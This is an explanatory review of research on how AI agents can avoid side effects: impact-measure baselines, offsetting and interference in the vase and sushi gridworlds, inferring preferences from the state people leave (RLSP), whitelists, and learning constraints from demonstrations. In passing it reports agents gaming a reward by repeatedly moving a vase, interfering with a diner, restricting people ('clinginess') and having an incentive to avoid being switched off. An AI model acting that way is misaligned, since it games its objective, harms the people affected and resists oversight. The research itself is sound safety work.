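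The stepwise baseline seemed to solve the problem. Once the vase is off the belt, the next comparison starts with it off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all three tests with this baseline, and Krakovna concluded at the time that it was clearly the better choice.

### The open door

Resetting the baseline at every step makes it harder to penalise delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing for one step would not have saved it, so a simple stepwise penalty does not count the damage. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing from now on. It compares this with what would happen if it had also done nothing one step earlier. The vase breaks in only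 the first prediction, so the agent is penalised for dropping it.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues describe a case that this repair does not solve. An agent has to go to a shop and must open the front door to leave the house. The wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door.

Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 0.2. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives this penalty when it opens the door, because the prediction now includes a broken vase. Walking away adds no penalty, since the vase would also break if the agent stood still. Closing the door takes time and doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. A measure that counts all changes would even penalize the agent again for saving the vase. The inaction baseline compares the result with a house whose door never opened, so the agent receives the 0.2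 penalty if it leaves the door open and no penalty if it closes it.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more dangerous example. An agent driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then keeps rolling at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. There is a red light ahead and a pedestrian on the crossing. The stepwise penalty penalizes the agent for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so it adds no further penalty.

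These cases changed Krakovna's view of the stepwise baseline, because closing the door and braking are both forms of offsetting. An agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task, such as an open door, and keep those that were the purpose of the task, such as a rescued vase. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either kind of effect, while the inaction baseline can create an incentive to undo both.

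Krakovna and colleagues recommend using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its own task. In the vase world, the designer would reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. Krakovna told AXRP that the original reward had been poorly designed. In the first version of the world, the agent repeatedly pushed the vase off the belt and back on to collect more points, so she made it impossible to catch the vase once it was back on the belt.

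Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects that follow from the finished work. Some tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns points throughout. And an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

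Doing nothing is also often hard to define. A cleaning robot can safely stand still, but a car on a winding road will crash if nobody steers. The stepwise baseline would not penalize an agent driving that car for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. The ordinary inaction baseline has a different problem when an agent works for a long time. After a year, it compares the present world with one in which the agent has been idle for a year, and the two may have little to do with each other. Krakovna suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent completes part of its task, but called this ad hoc.

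Recent papers have not settled on a replacement. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which has agents imagine the results of an action before taking it, uses the stepwise baseline because it penalizes the agent only once for each action and not at all for doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative that Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021 for agents that can hand decisions to a person. Its baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always hands over. This avoids the crashing car if the person can drive, but it needs an estimate of what that person would do.

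*RLVP* (2026) advises designers to penalise harmful acts but never omissions, and to pair each penalty with a credit for doing the right thing. A rule against omissions would not by itself make an agent close the door. A credit for closing it might, but the designer would have to think of the door beforehand.

### A definition of interference

The sushi world gave an example of interference without defining it. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a definition that considers an agent with no task. This agent should follow its *baseline policy*, the default course of action, which is usually to do nothing. If doing something else would increase the side-effect part of its reward, that part gives it an incentive to interfere.

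Let W(π) be the total side-effect reward that an agent expects from following policy π when its task reward is zero, and let π₀ be the baseline policy. There is an interference incentive if, for some policy π,

W(π) > W(π₀)

The paper's own method rewards the agent for remaining able to do future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. On its own, this reward fails the interference test. The paper shows this with two states, which can stand for "sushi on the belt" and "sushi eaten". By default, the first state changes into the second and never changes back, but the agent can prevent the change. A future task requires one state or the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has an incentive to keep the sushi from the diner unless the task that requires eaten sushi is at least 100 times as likely as the other.

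To remove this incentive, the researchers add an imaginary *reference agent*. They run the baseline policy for as long as the real agent has been working and start the reference agent from the resulting state. Both agents then attempt the same future task in simulation, and the real agent earns the reward only when both have reached the goal. Whichever arrives first has to wait. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *m*, the value of that task is

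γ^max(n, m)

where γ is the discount factor. In the sushi world, the diner has eaten the dish in the reference agent's version of events, so that agent can never complete a task that needs the dish. The value of the task is zero whatever the real agent does, and taking the sushi gains it nothing. If the task is to put flowers in a vase and the reference agent needs five steps, the value is at most 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. An agent that has broken its vase gets zero.

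This also explains why the method works in any *deterministic* world, where the same actions always have the same results. The larger of *n* and *m* is at least *m*, so no policy can earn more than γᵐ for a task. An agent that follows the baseline policy is in the same state as the reference agent and earns exactly γᵐ.

An agent with the future-task reward alone interfered with the sushi in every episode, and adding the reference agent reduced this to zero. When a neural network estimated the future-task values, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it. The number of side effects in the vase and box worlds was the same with and without the reference agent.

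The definition requires the baseline policy to be best when the agent has no task, but it doesn't rank the other policies. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed this out, and Krakovna agreed that the ranking could matter once a task reward made one of those policies the best choice. For example, two routes to the same goal might differ only in whether they disturb the sushi. Krakovna had not found a precise way to specify the right incentives in such cases.

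### A diner who may not come

The proof depends on the default being certain. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna gave the example of a diner who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent should leave the dish alone if the diner was going to come, and it should still not destroy the sushi if nobody was coming, because the sushi would then have remained available.

The reference agent fails here when chance affects its sushi and the real agent's sushi independently. The calculation is simplest for a future task that needs the sushi, without discounting. The reference agent's sushi survives with probability 0.9, and so does the real agent's if it does nothing, so both dishes survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the real agent hides its dish from the diner, its own sushi always survives, and the probability that both survive rises to 0.9. The agent therefore gains 0.09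 by hiding the food, which restores the incentive to interfere.

The gain disappears if the diner comes in both versions or in neither. Doing nothing and hiding the dish then both have a value of 0.9, while destroying the dish has a value of zero. In a simulator, the designer can ensure this by using the same *random seed*, the number that fixes all the chance events in a run, for both versions. Krakovna and colleagues suggest defining interference this way, but they say it is unclear how to do it outside a simulation.

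Better information about the diner would weaken the agent's incentive to hide the sushi. If *p* is the probability that the diner comes, the gain from hiding the dish is p(1 − p). This gain is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5, and it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain either way. An agent that could see the diner taking a seat would therefore have almost nothing to gain by hiding the dish. But many future events will remain uncertain even to a good observer.

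### A forecast for this belt and experience of other vases

The inaction baseline forecasts what will happen in one particular situation if the agent does nothing. In the vase world, it predicts that the vase will break. A model of normal conditions, learned from houses and shops, would predict an intact vase, because most vases there stay whole. If the designer scores outcomes by their log-probability under such a model, taking the vase off the belt raises the score. The agent then has no reason to put it back, so the bad kind of offsetting disappears.

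Armstrong hoped for results like this when he proposed learning from similar situations. But a vase on a belt is similar both to other vases and to other things on belts. Suppose the belt is in a recycling plant whose owner wants the old vases on it crushed. An agent with a model learned from houses has a reason to pull every vase off, which would be interference, while an agent with a model learned from recycling plants has a reason to let them break. The designer chooses between these outcomes by choosing the reference data, even if the penalty formula has no term for vases. Statisticians call a general version of this difficulty the *reference class problem*.

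The same choice affects the sushi test. Diners eat the dishes in records from sushi restaurants, but in records from a supermarket's refrigerated shelves, packs of sushi usually sit untouched for hours. An agent trained on the supermarket records could treat eating sushi as unusual and stop the diner from doing so. More supermarket data would only make the agent more confident in this mistake.

Even records from the right place can mislead, because a frequency in past data differs from a causal forecast of what will happen if the agent does nothing. Suppose 100 vases have travelled along the belt, and an attendant caught 95 of them before the end while the other five broke. With these same records, all future vases will break if the agent has replaced the attendant and does nothing, but about 95% will survive if the attendant is still there and the agent has some other job.

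The frequency shows what people were trying to achieve at the belt. The forecast for an unattended belt leaves that out, but it shows what the agent would be responsible for. When a commenter on Vika Krakovna's post asked whether a baseline should distinguish good defaults from bad ones, she replied that it describes what happens by default rather than what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects the agent didn't cause.

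In the same discussion, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it at each step in place of doing nothing. He thought this could help encode what should normally happen. For the car on the winding road, a simple policy that follows the road would be a much better comparison than letting go of the wheel, and the agent would again be penalized for spilling the coffee. But the door problem could remain if the simple policy doesn't close doors, because the comparison still restarts at every step.

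A designer could also combine the forecast with the learned model and penalise an outcome only if it is less normal than what would have happened without the agent. In the vase world, the agent could rescue the vase without a penalty and would gain nothing by putting the vase back. In the recycling plant, it would gain nothing by pulling vases off the belt, even if it had learned its model from houses. If it left the front door open and the vase broke as a result, it would be penalised for the broken vase, provided the forecast started from before it opened the door.

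None of the experiments described above tested this combination, and the result would still depend on the reference data. A model learned from restaurants would heavily penalize taking the sushi, because a removed dish and a hungry diner rarely occur together there. The supermarket model records only whether the sushi is still there, so it treats a dish pushed off the belt but left whole as more normal than an eaten one. Under that model, the agent would incur no penalty for taking the sushi, and it would leave the diner hungry if the route through the dish were one step shorter.

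## Inferring preferences from the state people have left

A record of what usually happens shows how often vases survive and how often diners eat their sushi, but not whether anyone made an effort to bring about those outcomes. Shah and colleagues built on their observation about the vase that people walk around to develop a method for finding signs of such effort. If Alice has been crossing a room for weeks and the vase in the middle of the floor is unbroken, a robot using this method could infer from one look at the room that she cares about the vase, without watching or asking her.

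Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, argue by elimination that Alice wants her vase intact. If she wanted it broken, she would have broken it already, and if she didn't care either way, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. But the robot should not conclude from dust on the vase that she likes it dusty, because dust settles whatever she wants.

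### Adding up the possible histories

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward a person seems to be pursuing from their behaviour. This usually requires recordings of the behaviour, but RLSP uses only the final state. To make up for this, the designer supplies the environment's dynamics (the probability that each action leads to each next state), the number of steps *T* for which Alice has been active, and a list of features such as "number of broken vases".

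RLSP assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s) = θ · f(s), and it has to find the weights θ. A negative weight on broken vases means that she dislikes them. It also assumes that she chooses her actions with the probabilities

π(a | s, θ) = exp U(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp U(s, a′)

where U(s, a) is the total reward she can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Researchers call such a person *Boltzmann-rational*. She nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when the difference is small.

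The probability of the observed state s₀ is then

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs over every history of states and actions that ends in s₀. Each history's probability is the probability of its first state, s₋T, multiplied at each step by the probability that Alice takes the action and the probability P that the action leads to the next state.

RLSP searches for the weights that make s₀ most likely, while mildly favoring small weights. It starts from a guess and calculates how the weights would have to change to make each history more probable. It averages these changes, counting likelier histories more heavily, then updates the weights and repeats until they stop changing much.

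### Care or luck

A small example shows how the sum distinguishes care from luck. Suppose Alice can cross the room by a direct path, which has a 50% chance of breaking the vase, or by a detour, which never breaks it but reduces her reward by 1. Breaking the vase gives her a reward of −6 if she wants it whole, 0 if she is indifferent, and +6 if she wants it broken.

If Alice doesn't care whether the vase breaks, the direct path is worth 0 to her and the detour −1, so she takes the detour with probability e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.27. If she wants the vase intact, the direct path is worth −3 on average, and that probability rises to e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or 0.88. The vase can also survive because she took the direct path and happened not to break it. The last column treats ten crossings as ten separate decisions.

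| Alice's attitude | Detour | Direct path, lucky | Vase whole after 1 crossing | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it broken | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| Indifferent | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.011 |
| Wants it whole | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

After one crossing, the vase is only 1.5 times as likely to be intact if Alice cares about it as if she doesn't. After ten crossings, it is about 50 times as likely, because an indifferent Alice would probably have broken it by then.

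The result depends heavily on how likely the direct path is to break the vase. If the vase breaks only once in a hundred crossings, its chance of surviving ten crossings is about 0.93 whether or not Alice cares about it, so the robot learns almost nothing from finding the vase intact.

### Tests in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues built five gridworlds in which the robot's stated reward leaves out something Alice wants (one also has an easier version with a complete stated reward). The robot acted on the sum of the stated reward and the reward it inferred. The researchers compared it with a robot that followed only the stated reward, one penalised for any change from the features it first observed, and one that used relative reachability, which penalises lost options. They tuned the weights of both penalties and of the inferred reward.

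| World | Stated reward only | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, complete reward | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
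| Vase out of Alice's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Because the train's position is one of the features, the robot with the simple penalty immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. RLSP gave the position no weight, since the train moves regardless of what Alice wants, but gave broken trains a negative weight.

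In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps unless someone puts in a new battery. There were two spare batteries at the start, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is still running. Both penalties treat using up the last battery as damage. The RLSP robot inferred that Alice wants the train to run and delivered the battery. But it also inferred that she dislikes batteries, because wanting fewer batteries and wanting a running train are almost equally good explanations of what it saw. In a house without a train, a robot with those weights might throw the batteries away.

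The stated reward in the apple world is zero. The robot finds two apples in a basket that was empty at the start, infers that Alice wants apples picked, and picks more. Shah and colleagues doubt whether this is always desirable, since a robot might do a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

In the last world, the vase stands far from any route Alice would sensibly take but directly in the robot's way. Alice never had a reason to go near it, so its survival is no evidence that she took care, and the robot breaks it. Both penalties protect this vase because they don't depend on what Alice did.

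### Mistakes about the starting point and the time span

The results above assume that the robot knows where Alice started. When the researchers told it only that every starting state was equally likely, it still succeeded in the other worlds and now also avoided the distant vase, since Alice might have started at the door behind the vase and would then have had to walk around it. Uncertainty also corrected the robot's smaller mistake of giving carpets a slightly positive weight. It had made this mistake with a known start because the few histories it considered mostly crossed carpets.

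A mistake about *T* does more harm. If the robot believes Alice has been active for only a step or two, almost any preference fits what it sees. If it greatly overestimates how long she has been active, it still learns what not to break but misjudges her projects, because picking only two apples in 100 steps would mean she didn't want apples much. Shah and colleagues report that performance fell towards, but not below, that of the stated reward alone, though they caution that this may be specific to gridworlds.

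The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving everything as it is. Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias" and suggests treating the inferred reward as an initial belief about what the person wants, which the robot then updates by interacting with them. The original paper suggests looking for the part of the reward that people with different errands share, to separate the things Alice wants left alone from her own errand.

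### Running the past backwards

Adding up every history is feasible only where there are few states. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, therefore sample likely histories instead. In their version, Deep RLSP, one neural network guesses which action led to the observed state and another guesses the state before that action. Repeating this produces a possible past. The program then returns to the beginning of that past and simulates forwards, with a policy trained on the current reward weights. It changes the weights in proportion to

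(features in the backward histories) − (features in the forward simulations)

Suppose the vase is intact but the current weights imply that Alice wants it broken. The vase is intact in the backward histories but broken in the forward simulations, so the update raises the reward for intact vases. The weights stop changing once the two sets of simulations match.

Deep RLSP learns its features and both backward models from data, but the researchers used the simulator itself for the forward dynamics. When they tried to learn those too, the resulting behaviour worked in the learned model but failed in the real environment.

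They tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots that have to balance a pendulum, run or hop. For each task, they trained an agent on the true reward and took between 1 and 50 states from its runs. Deep RLSP was given only these states, although each included the speed of the joints as well as their position. The table gives the scores with a single state, averaged over three repetitions. "Stay similar" rewards the robot for features like those in the observed state, without considering what happened before it. GAIL, an imitation method, was also given the action taken and the state that followed.

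| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Stay similar | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

With ten states, Deep RLSP scored 6,917 and 7,917 on the two cheetah tasks and 2,998 on the second version of the hopper. These are respectable scores for a method that is never given a reward, but "stay similar" did as well or better on most of the running and hopping tasks. A snapshot of a running cheetah that includes its speeds apparently specifies running well enough without any history. The pendulum score is also less reliable than it looks. Its standard error is 299, about what one good run and two failures would produce, and the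 researchers had to add recordings of an expert because random movements never keep the pendulum up.

Simulating the past mattered more for unusual skills. From a single state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance in roughly the same way, though it sometimes fell over. "Stay similar" did not learn anything like this. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to copy jumping closely. With hand-written features, it also behaved correctly in all the gridworlds that the original method had solved, while "stay similar" failed in several, including the battery world, where it inferred that nobody should use up batteries.

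Lindner and colleagues report two failures that would matter for a household robot. They could simulate only about ten steps into the past before errors in the backward models built up. For the unusual skills, the inferred rewards produced good behaviour when the agent optimised them a little but worse behaviour when it optimised them thoroughly. After thorough optimisation, a cheetah meant to balance tended to fall over or do forward flips. None of the large simulations tested whether a robot avoids side effects. The "human" and the robot also had the same body in these simulations, so the robot could copy the behaviour it had inferred.

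### What the robot has to know about Alice and her house

To infer Alice's preferences, a robot has to know what would have happened without her efforts. A robot that doesn't know dust settles by itself can explain a dusty vase only by assuming that Alice likes dust. An ordinary photograph gives little help with this. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) describes the number of past events that could explain a single colour image as unbounded, and narrows them down by adding ultraviolet and thermal images, which show traces of recent actions before they fade. Such traces might show that somebody has just moved a vase, but not that people have avoided it for a year.

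The robot also needs a reasonably accurate model of how Alice makes decisions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. Unless the robot's model includes the other demands on Bob's time, it will infer that he doesn't mind the mess, because he could have tidied up and didn't. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that allow for people's mistakes have assumed that people keep making decisions in the same way. That assumption doesn't hold for someone who has just moved in and is still finding out which shelves wobble.

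Even complete recordings of people's behaviour would not be enough to determine their preferences because, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A single state contains even less information than the behaviour that produced it. Most homes also have more than one occupant, but RLSP would explain the state of a living room as the work of one person with one set of preferences. The room may instead be a compromise that no occupant would have chosen alone.

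### Rare things that took effort

These assumptions are more demanding than those of a model of normal conditions, which only has to count how often things occur. But they allow RLSP to infer that rarely seen things are valuable. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, a blog post on the Deep RLSP paper, Lindner and Shah (2021) give the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most people would immediately take care not to knock it down, even if they had never seen one before, because someone must have built it.

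With a frequency model, an agent gains reward by knocking down a house of cards. Suppose one room in 10,000 contains a house of cards and one in 100 contains a heap of cards. Knocking the house down makes the room 100 times more normal, so an agent rewarded with α times the log-probability gains 4.6α. Penalising only outcomes that are less normal than what would have happened without the agent doesn't prevent this, because the heap is more normal than the standing house.

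RLSP treats the improbability of a house of cards as evidence that someone wanted it. Suppose the house took 20 placements, and someone who didn't care about the result would get each one right half the time. That person would have about a one in a million chance of building the house, while someone who wanted it and got each placement right 95% of the time would have a 36% chance. The robot can infer this preference without having seen another house of cards, but it needs a model of how cards fall.

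Counting how often conditions occur works better than inferring preferences from the current state when people have neglected something. If Alice's window has been cracked for a year because she can't afford to repair it, a robot that thinks she could have had it repaired will conclude that she doesn't mind the crack. A robot that has learned what is normal will treat the crack as unusual, because most windows are intact.

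Household robots can draw on both kinds of evidence. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot has to put away new objects based on where the user's things already are and on earlier observations of the user arranging them. The shelves show where the user tends to put things, but frequency alone would not show whether the user wants the mugs next to the kettle or just had free space there.

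### Unfinished plans

A robot that infers preferences from a person's effort can be misled if the person hasn't finished. RLSP's formula assumes that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives, so whatever she has done so far looks like the result she wanted. If the robot arrives the evening before a holiday and finds her packed suitcases in the hall, it may infer that she likes them there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people make long plans and that a robot that sees only part of one may infer the wrong reward. More recent work doesn't always assume that a person's plans end when the AI arrives. In the Minecraft world of *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a human player builds for a long time before the designer may add an AI, and the world would go on improving if the AI were never added.

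The sushi dish is also part of an unfinished plan. A chef has sliced the fish, shaped the rice and put the dish on the belt. None of that happens by accident, so a robot that sees the dish has good evidence that somebody wanted it there. If the robot takes the dish on the belt to be the goal, it has a reason to keep the diner away from it. A penalty on changes to the starting state produces the same interference.

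In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) also infer what someone wants from a single snapshot, but they assume that the snapshot could come from any point along the person's path, so the person may still be on the way somewhere. In one of their gridworlds, a figure stands next to a green key. People who see the picture infer that the figure wants a blue gem, for which it needs the key, and the program gives the same answer. Because the program traces paths backwards from the snapshot, it needs about 10 samples for each possible goal, while an earlier method needed more than 300,000 in a similar small grid.

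The program chooses among goals the researchers listed, and they didn't ask it to avoid side effects in these experiments. But a robot that reasoned this way could treat the sushi, like the key, as a step towards another goal, if "diner fed" was one of the goals it considered.

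## Learning permitted changes and hidden constraints from examples

A robot can also learn what it may do from examples of acceptable behaviour. People can show it which changes are harmless, let it watch which actions they avoid, or tell it when it has done something wrong. With any of these methods, the robot has to decide how to treat changes that the examples leave out. A change may be missing because it is harmful, such as driving through a vase, or only because nobody happened to make it, such as moving a sofa.

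### A list of permitted changes

Turner's whitelisting, described in *Worrying about the Vase*, starts from objects. The agent divides what it sees into objects and gives each one a probability for every class it knows, such as 0.9 for "vase" and 0.1 for "shards". It watches videos of acceptable changes and records which classes turned into which. It then does its task with the reward

R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Penalty_W(s, s′)

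Here *s* and *s′* are the states before and after action *a*, and W is the whitelist. The penalty is proportional to the amount of probability that moves between classes in ways not on the whitelist. If the robot hits the vase and its probabilities change to 0.1 for "vase" and 0.9 for "shards", then 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards", and all of it counts toward the penalty.

The list permits changes only in the direction observed. An agent that has seen someone glue shards into a vase may do the same, but it may not break a vase. The agent may also combine permitted changes. If people in the videos dry fresh flowers and compost dried ones, the agent may turn fresh flowers into compost, though nobody has shown it that change.

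Turner tested the method in 100 random gridworlds of at most 5×5 squares. The agents earned a reward for reaching a goal quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking things. To imitate imperfect vision, Turner varied the agent's confidence in each object's true class around 0.8. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable noise levels, the agent with the whitelist finished every level without a side effect. However, the simulation supplied the classes, so the test shows little about a robot that has to find objects in a real room.

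### Damage that the list misses

The agent notices damage only if an object changes class. In Turner's example, someone wipes a hard drive with a powerful magnet, and the penalty is zero because it is still a hard drive. Scratching a vase also brings no penalty, since it is still a vase. Finer classes would catch more damage, but people would then have to provide examples of many more harmless changes.

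Turner also suggests doing without fixed classes. The agent would represent each object as a point in a learned space where similar objects lie close together, and score a change from z₁ to z₂ by its distance from the nearest change in the examples:

min [ d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end) ]

The minimum is over all the recorded changes, each with its own start and end. An agent that has seen people fill mugs would therefore receive a small penalty for filling a teacup. But a scratched vase is probably close to an unscratched one too, so this version might also fail to penalize the scratch.

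The penalty can also miss slow or delayed damage. Turner's agent discounts small shifts in belief that could be sensor noise, so it could avoid the penalty by causing damage slowly. If the penalty covers only the latest action, it misses delayed damage, as the simple stepwise penalty does. In an example from a comment on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt is penalized only if the change from "vase near belt" to "vase on belt" is missing from the list of permitted changes, so whoever makes the list has to know where the belt leads.

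The agent is also penalized for changes that people make, so it has a reason to interfere with them. Turner calls such an agent "clingy". If the examples contain no meals, a diner who eats the sushi causes an unlisted change, and the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away first. Listing the change from "sushi" to "empty plate" removes that incentive, but it also lets the agent throw the sushi in the bin, since the list does not record who emptied the plate or whether anyone ate.

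One commenter on Turner's post objected that a safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI worse, and that whitelisting would do so by giving it a reason to reduce everyone's impact. Krakovna's remedy for interference, the inaction baseline, helps only partly because, as Turner pointed out, people also react to what an agent does. If the agent cures sick people, they will go on to break things they would not otherwise have broken, so a clingy agent might cure them and then keep them from doing anything at all.

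### Shortcuts that nobody takes

A whitelist treats everything outside the examples as suspect. An observer who knows what people are trying to achieve can be more selective. If people carrying dishes always walk around a vase, even though the direct route would save time, they probably have a reason. The fact that they never walk behind the sofa needs no special explanation, because that route would take longer anyway.

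Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this into a calculation. The robot knows the task reward and has a model of the environment, and it looks for *constraints*, meaning states, actions or features that people must avoid. It assumes that people choose a route ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp R(ξ) / Z

where R(ξ) is the route's total reward and Z is the sum of exp R over all available routes. A constraint C removes some routes from that sum. If it removes none of the N routes that people actually took, the probability of seeing those routes is

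P(D | C) = Π exp R(ξ) / Z(C)ᴺ

The product over the demonstrations D does not depend on C, so the most likely constraint is the one that minimizes Z(C). That constraint lowers Z(C) by removing the routes that people would most probably have taken without it.

Suppose a room has a four-step shortcut past a vase, a six-step detour and a ten-step route behind a sofa. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a robot sees five people take the detour.

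| Forbidden routes | Chance that one person takes the detour | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.00002 |
| Behind the sofa | 0.119 | 0.00002 |
| Past the vase | 0.982 | 0.91 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the shortcut makes the observations about 38,000 times as likely, while forbidding the sofa route raises their probability by only 1%. Forbidding both makes the observations most likely, so without a further restriction, the method would forbid everything that nobody did.

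Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one would barely improve the fit. They measure the fit with a divergence, which in this example is minus the logarithm of the detour's probability. Forbidding the shortcut lowers the divergence from 2.13 to 0.02. Also forbidding the sofa route would lower it by only another 0.02, less than their threshold of 0.1, so the robot adds no second constraint.

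In a test on a 9×9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds, and those it found were real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever do that anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm could fit the data well while inferring many constraints that didn't exist.

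In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had first learned the volunteers' usual preferences from walks through the empty space. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and marked three squares outside it as forbidden. This is encouraging for so few people, but an obstacle in the middle of the floor affects almost every walk, while a fragile ornament on a side table would affect very few.

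All the demonstrations must also respect the constraint. If one of 100 people knocks over the vase, the algorithm can no longer forbid breaking it. Whitelists have a similar weakness, since one video of a breaking vase would make breakage a permitted change. A model of normal conditions would instead record that vases break in 1% of cases.

### Separating the unsafe from the untaken

Inferring constraints from people's behaviour depends on knowing what they want. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour. People may take a longer route past a window because the shortcut is forbidden or because they like the view. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse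 Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that penalises larger sets.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses more varied examples. In its kitchen example, a robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A robot that has seen only sandwich-making may conclude that it must stay away from the sink, because nobody went there. If it has also seen people wash up, it can drop that rule but keep the one about plates, which holds for both jobs. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already looked for constraints shared across tasks, by sampling more efficient courses of action that were open to the demonstrator but not taken.

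Varied examples help a robot learn a constraint, but identifying it exactly takes many of them. Kim and colleagues give a condition for exact identification that requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, with the constraint limiting every policy. For a room of 100 squares with four actions in each, that means 400 policies. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems and prove a weaker guarantee. If the true constraint is among those the robot considers, then with enough training the robot can get at least as much reward as the expert while being almost as safe. This guarantee applies to the task the expert demonstrated and may not hold for a new one.

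### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) states that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and tests a method that aims to need fewer by having the learner help choose them. The tests included a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm with seven joints. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, address excessive caution. Their algorithm scores each action by both its expected reward and its apparent safety, so the agent can still take some high-reward actions that might be unsafe.

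The strongest recent results are in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026). Their program learns constraints from safe demonstrations alone, whereas earlier methods often had to try out unsafe behaviour or use recordings of it. The program uses the demonstrations to learn how actions change the environment, then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and simulates the results. If an altered sequence would have earned more reward than the expert's, the program treats it as probably forbidden.

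If the expert chose the best permitted course of action, any alternative with a higher reward must break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The comparison includes an estimate of future reward, so a short-term gain that leads to a dead end does not count as an improvement.

In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions was 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, which also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, reached 0.425. In five simulations of walking or running robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the earlier one. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot, which had 2.8 violating steps in 1,000 instead of 87.5, though the earlier figure varied greatly between runs. The robot's reward was about a tenth lower with the new method.

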